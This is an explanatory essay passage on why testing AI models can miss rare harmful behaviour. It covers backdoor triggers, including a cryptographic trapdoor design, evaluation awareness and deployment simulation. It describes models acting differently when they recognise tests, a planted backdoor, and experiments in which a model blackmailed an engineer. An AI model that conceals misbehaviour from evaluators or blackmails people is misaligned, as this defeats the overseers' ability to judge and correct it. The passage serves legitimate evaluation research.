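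Srivastava uses Le Cam's method to calculate how far such a difference can mislead an evaluator. Compare a safe model with one that is harmful on every trigger prompt and otherwise produces exactly the same outputs. A random test prompt can distinguish them only if it meets the trigger, so the total variation distance after one run is at most t. After N runs, 1 − TV is at least (1 − t)ᴺ, which is the chance that no prompt has met the trigger. The two models' harmful rates in deployment differ by d. Any estimate of the deployment rate therefore has an average error, for at least one of the models, of at least

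(d/4) · (1 − t)ᴺ

Suppose d is 1 in 1,000, so the harmful rate in deployment is either zero or 10 in 10,000. The table also gives errors per 10,000.

| Test prompts | Chance that none meets the trigger, if t is 1 in a million | Smallest average error, if t is 1 in a million | Smallest average error, if t is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
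| 3 million | 5% | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.0001 | 2.5 |

The bound is a best case for the evaluator. Someone with no information can do no better than guess 5 in 10,000, which is off by 5 in 10,000 in either case.

If t is above zero, the bound approaches zero as N grows, so the problem is too few runs. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs about 3/t prompts for a 95 percent chance of hitting the trigger at least once. Only the last column describes an evaluation that can never succeed, although a trigger mass of 1 in a trillion would be just as hopeless in practice.

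### Choosing the prompts

Evaluators don't have to draw prompts at random. A red team can try different dates, languages and professions, and follow up anything odd. Srivastava's second theorem shows that this gains nothing if the trigger has no pattern. Imagine a hash function, a rule that scrambles any text into a number between 0 and 1, and a model that misbehaves whenever the number for a prompt is below t. Earlier results reveal nothing about the next number, so each new prompt meets the trigger with probability t, however the evaluator chose it. The chance of meeting it within N prompts is at most Nt, and the average error is at least

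(t/4) · (1 − Nt)

This formula is much weaker than the first because it has t in place of d. A trigger scattered at random over all prompts is on average as common among users' requests as among test prompts. If t is 1 in a million and there are 10,000 test prompts, the bound on the error is only about 1 in 4 million. The theorem shows that when harms are too rare for the testing budget, a clever search may do no better than random sampling.

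### A trigger that only an accomplice can produce

A patternless trigger can be absent from testing and common in deployment only if somebody knows it. Srivastava's third construction uses a secret function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a key called a trapdoor. Each prompt contains two strings of n bits, and the model misbehaves if the function turns the second string into the first. When n is 128, a random pair passes this check about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Someone with the trapdoor can pick any first string and calculate a matching second one, so every prompt from that person meets the trigger and d is 1. Srivastava proves that an evaluator with realistic computing power, who can only send prompts and read outputs, can do almost no better than guess whether a model is this one or a safe one.

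The proof requires the function to stay secret, because an evaluator who could compute it could choose any second string, calculate the first and send the pair. A simpler design, a model that misbehaves on seeing a long random password, would pass the same tests, and showing this requires no assumption about cryptography. With the trapdoor, however, the accomplice can send a different pair each time, so a developer who intercepts one cannot stop the attack by blocking it. Both designs need someone to send the trigger after release, so they describe sabotage and are poor models of accidental flaws.

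### What the bounds leave open

Srivastava states that these are worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers. The hidden model is hard to catch because it behaves exactly like a safe one without the trigger, and because in the hash and trapdoor constructions the trigger has no structure. A trigger that arose in training would more probably be a recognisable idea, such as a late date or an absent supervisor, and might also affect answers to similar prompts. Existing methods for finding backdoors depend on such clues. Some look for clusters in a model's activations or regularities in its weights, and others change a prompt slightly and check whether the output changes suddenly.

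The first theorem is too optimistic in one respect. It fixes d in advance, so an evaluator who finds the trigger knows everything. In reality, finding a trigger doesn't reveal how common it will be in deployment. If 10 of 10 million test prompts met the trigger condition, the evaluator would have a fair estimate of t. But the results would be the same whether 1 in a million user requests would meet it or 1 in 10, and more tests of the same kind would not narrow that range. Finding the trigger would still be useful, because the developer could correct the fault or search records of real traffic for similar requests.

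### Tests that the model has already seen

A model can also pass every test because it learnt the tests. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can infer when the test items may have been in the training data. Training might have taught the model the right response to each of those items and nothing about any others. In effect, the trigger is then any prompt outside the test set, so t is zero and d is the share of real requests that aren't in the test set.

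Talwar proves that outputs on such a test set are sufficient only if real use is concentrated on a small number of items. Word use comes close to this. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 distinct words account for nearly 93 percent of the text and 100,000 account for nearly 99 percent. If a text-to-speech program pronounces those 10,000 words correctly, it can fail on only about 7 percent of the collection, even if it merely memorised their pronunciations. Meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000 this way would require a test set that covered 99.99 percent of real requests, which is not feasible for a general chatbot.

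Fresh prompts help, and Talwar shows that they can do so even without an answer key if the correct answers obey a known rule that lets the evaluator check one against another. Safety evaluators often have an easier task, since a judge can grade a harmful answer without knowing the ideal one.

### Models that can recognise a test

The trigger that most concerns evaluators is any sign that a conversation is real. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's ability to recognise a test, known as "evaluation awareness", by giving it complete transcripts of its own work in a fresh session and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts from each of six groups of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues of format, such as exam-style questions or a request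 for a file named solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

On these figures, the two trigger masses could be far apart. One of the six groups of transcripts came from tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of the model's own. The detector mistook only 0.01 percent of that group for real use. If a model misbehaved only when this detector would classify the conversation as real, t would be 1 in 10,000 on those tests and d would be about 95 percent. If it then misbehaved in 1 in 1,000 of the conversations that looked real, the rate of harmful behaviour would be 1 in 10 million in the tests and almost 1 in 1,000 in deployment.

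That model is hypothetical, and the detector had a complete transcript and a direct question, both of which a model at work lacks. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. They found explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test in 27 percent of the scheming tests, 1.2 percent of the tests for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task), and 0.018 percent of real conversations.

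### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers find a pattern in its activations that accompanies this recognition, then strengthen or suppress the pattern while the model runs. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* used this technique on several open models, with opposite results. Suppressing the pattern in Qwen3 raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 20 to 42 percent, so ordinary tests would have made it look safer than it was. In QwQ, strengthening the pattern raised that share from 36 to 56 percent. A model may comply more readily when nothing seems to be at stake, in which case tests would exaggerate the danger.

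Most experiments on misaligned behaviour suggest that tests understate it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing patterns linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises an experiment in which a model could blackmail someone. Removing 28 patterns linked to evaluation awareness cut the share of runs in which the model said it recognised a test from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180 runs. By the rule of three, seeing no blackmail in 180 runs gives an upper bound of 1.7 percent on its rate, but the altered model's rate was 7 percent.

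Changing a model's activations can have side effects, so the lost recognition may not account for all of that increase. Other experiments change the model's written reasoning instead. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or removing remarks about a test changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

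A small effect of this kind doesn't prove that recognition is harmless, because a model may act on it without writing anything down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of label, to Python code more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and for a smaller model the difference was 65 points. Researchers gave these models the habit, so the result shows how a check can fail, but not how often ordinary models behave this way.

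*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open models without special training. In every model, a simple measure of the activations could distinguish test prompts from real conversations moderately well. Yet at least 94 percent of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign of awareness, and the measure barely predicted which responses did. The measure may partly reflect the differences in subject and style between the test prompts and the conversations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

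An evaluator therefore can't infer the size or even the direction of the distortion from how often a model mentions tests. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on the tests so often that the results seemed unreliable.

### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the main attempt to make t match d. Williams and colleagues proceed as follows:

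1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit on the replies to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed automated judge. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same judges to real traffic and compare.

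The detector that recognised nearly every traditional test classed 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. A model that misbehaved only when a conversation looked real would therefore misbehave about as often in the simulation as in deployment.

Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the measurements. The table shows some of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

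| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

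The first two forecasts are impressive, especially the threefold rise in lying about tools. The last is the 21-fold miss mentioned earlier, where the simulation implied a large fall but the rate tripled. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how well the simulation predicts changes, because behaviours that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and the planned statistical test gave no support for the hypothesis that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). It did better where forecasts matter more, beating that assumption in 8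 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because these prompts came from the right distribution, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Realistic prompts alone therefore don't make a test representative, because a model's behaviour can also depend on how its tools respond.

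This is hardest for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. OpenAI simulated its internal coding agents, using a model to imitate their tools, and a GPT-5.4 judge compared real sessions with simulated ones. When the imitating model had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for alignment tests.

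WildChat, the public set of conversations that outside auditors can use, dates from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 of these conversations to run the simulation with five OpenAI models. They found that 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real use. The simulation also reproduced GPT-5.1's misuse of the browser tool at a rate similar to the real one, although the prompts were written before that behaviour existed. But WildChat contains very little work with tools, and the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to it. Forecasts from public data are therefore useful for ordinary conversation but much less so for agents.

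The simulation finds only what occurs in its sample, however realistic the conversations are, so it would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy, but add that it would not help if the new model has abilities that old conversations never use. Importance sampling also would not expose the model that misbehaves from 2032, because no conversation recorded before then would convincingly pass for one from that year.

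### Examining the model itself

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) uses the 2032 model to argue for examining a model's internals. An evaluator who can only send prompts must write one that the model treats as coming from 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not work, because a capable model could detect that the events described don't fit the new date. An evaluator who could read the model's internals might find the branch that depends on the date and remove it without ever triggering it.

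Hilton also proposes an intermediate step, in which the evaluator needs only a distribution of articles where a convincing one is possible. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, but a program can fill in names and other details at random. Suppose the model checks three details, and a random article passes each check once in 1,000 times. All three would pass about once in a billion articles, which sampling would almost certainly miss. A method that identified three neurons, each performing one check, and established that harm follows when all three are active could calculate the probability without finding a single convincing article. Hilton gave this example of randomised details when an audience member asked how anyone would choose a distribution that contains an unknown trigger. It only partly answers the question, because the evaluator must already suspect that the date matters.

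No method can yet do this for a large model. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small models, importance sampling still did better than the methods based on activations. Hilton's group has since turned to theory and conjectures that an algorithm that uses the model's structure can match or beat random sampling at estimating anything random sampling can estimate. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not by itself guarantee that such an algorithm could estimate rates too small to sample.

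Srivastava's last theorem covers a simpler tool, a probe that reads the activations and reports whether a prompt has met the trigger. Its quality, γ, is the share of trigger prompts it recognises plus the share of other prompts it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the harmful rate in deployment to within e, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, it is enough to have

N = (18 / (γ²e²)) · log(12/η)

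prompts from deployment and the same number from testing. For a probe that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of prompt, an error of 1 percentage point and η at 5 percent, this comes to 1.2 million of each. But an evaluator who had prompts from deployment could simply run the model on them and count the harmful outputs. The same kind of calculation shows that about 18,400 runs would then be enough. The theorem therefore offers no way round a lack of deployment prompts, and a probe is more useful where a judge cannot recognise the harm from the output.

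More flexible tools can suggest what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but declined, and its reasoning did not mention a test. The tool's description of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

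The tool reported awareness more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic. It reported awareness in two of 50 coding sessions from real use, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. In a separate exercise, automated auditors with the tool were better at finding the cause of misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

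The descriptions often contain false details, however, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, and further training did not make these rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes that recur across several words more than single claims. Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so they can't check the tool's reports of awareness against the truth, and its rate of misses is unknown. Like a probe, the tool reads only what is active during a run. In the 2032 model, it might reveal the date check in every conversation without revealing the harmful behaviour that the check would trigger.

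An evaluator can try to bring out that behaviour by altering the result of the check, as the experiments on blackmail did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that this can work. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew which condition to alter, but an evaluator facing an unknown trigger would not. The failure rate of an altered model is also not the rate that users will encounter, which still depends on d.
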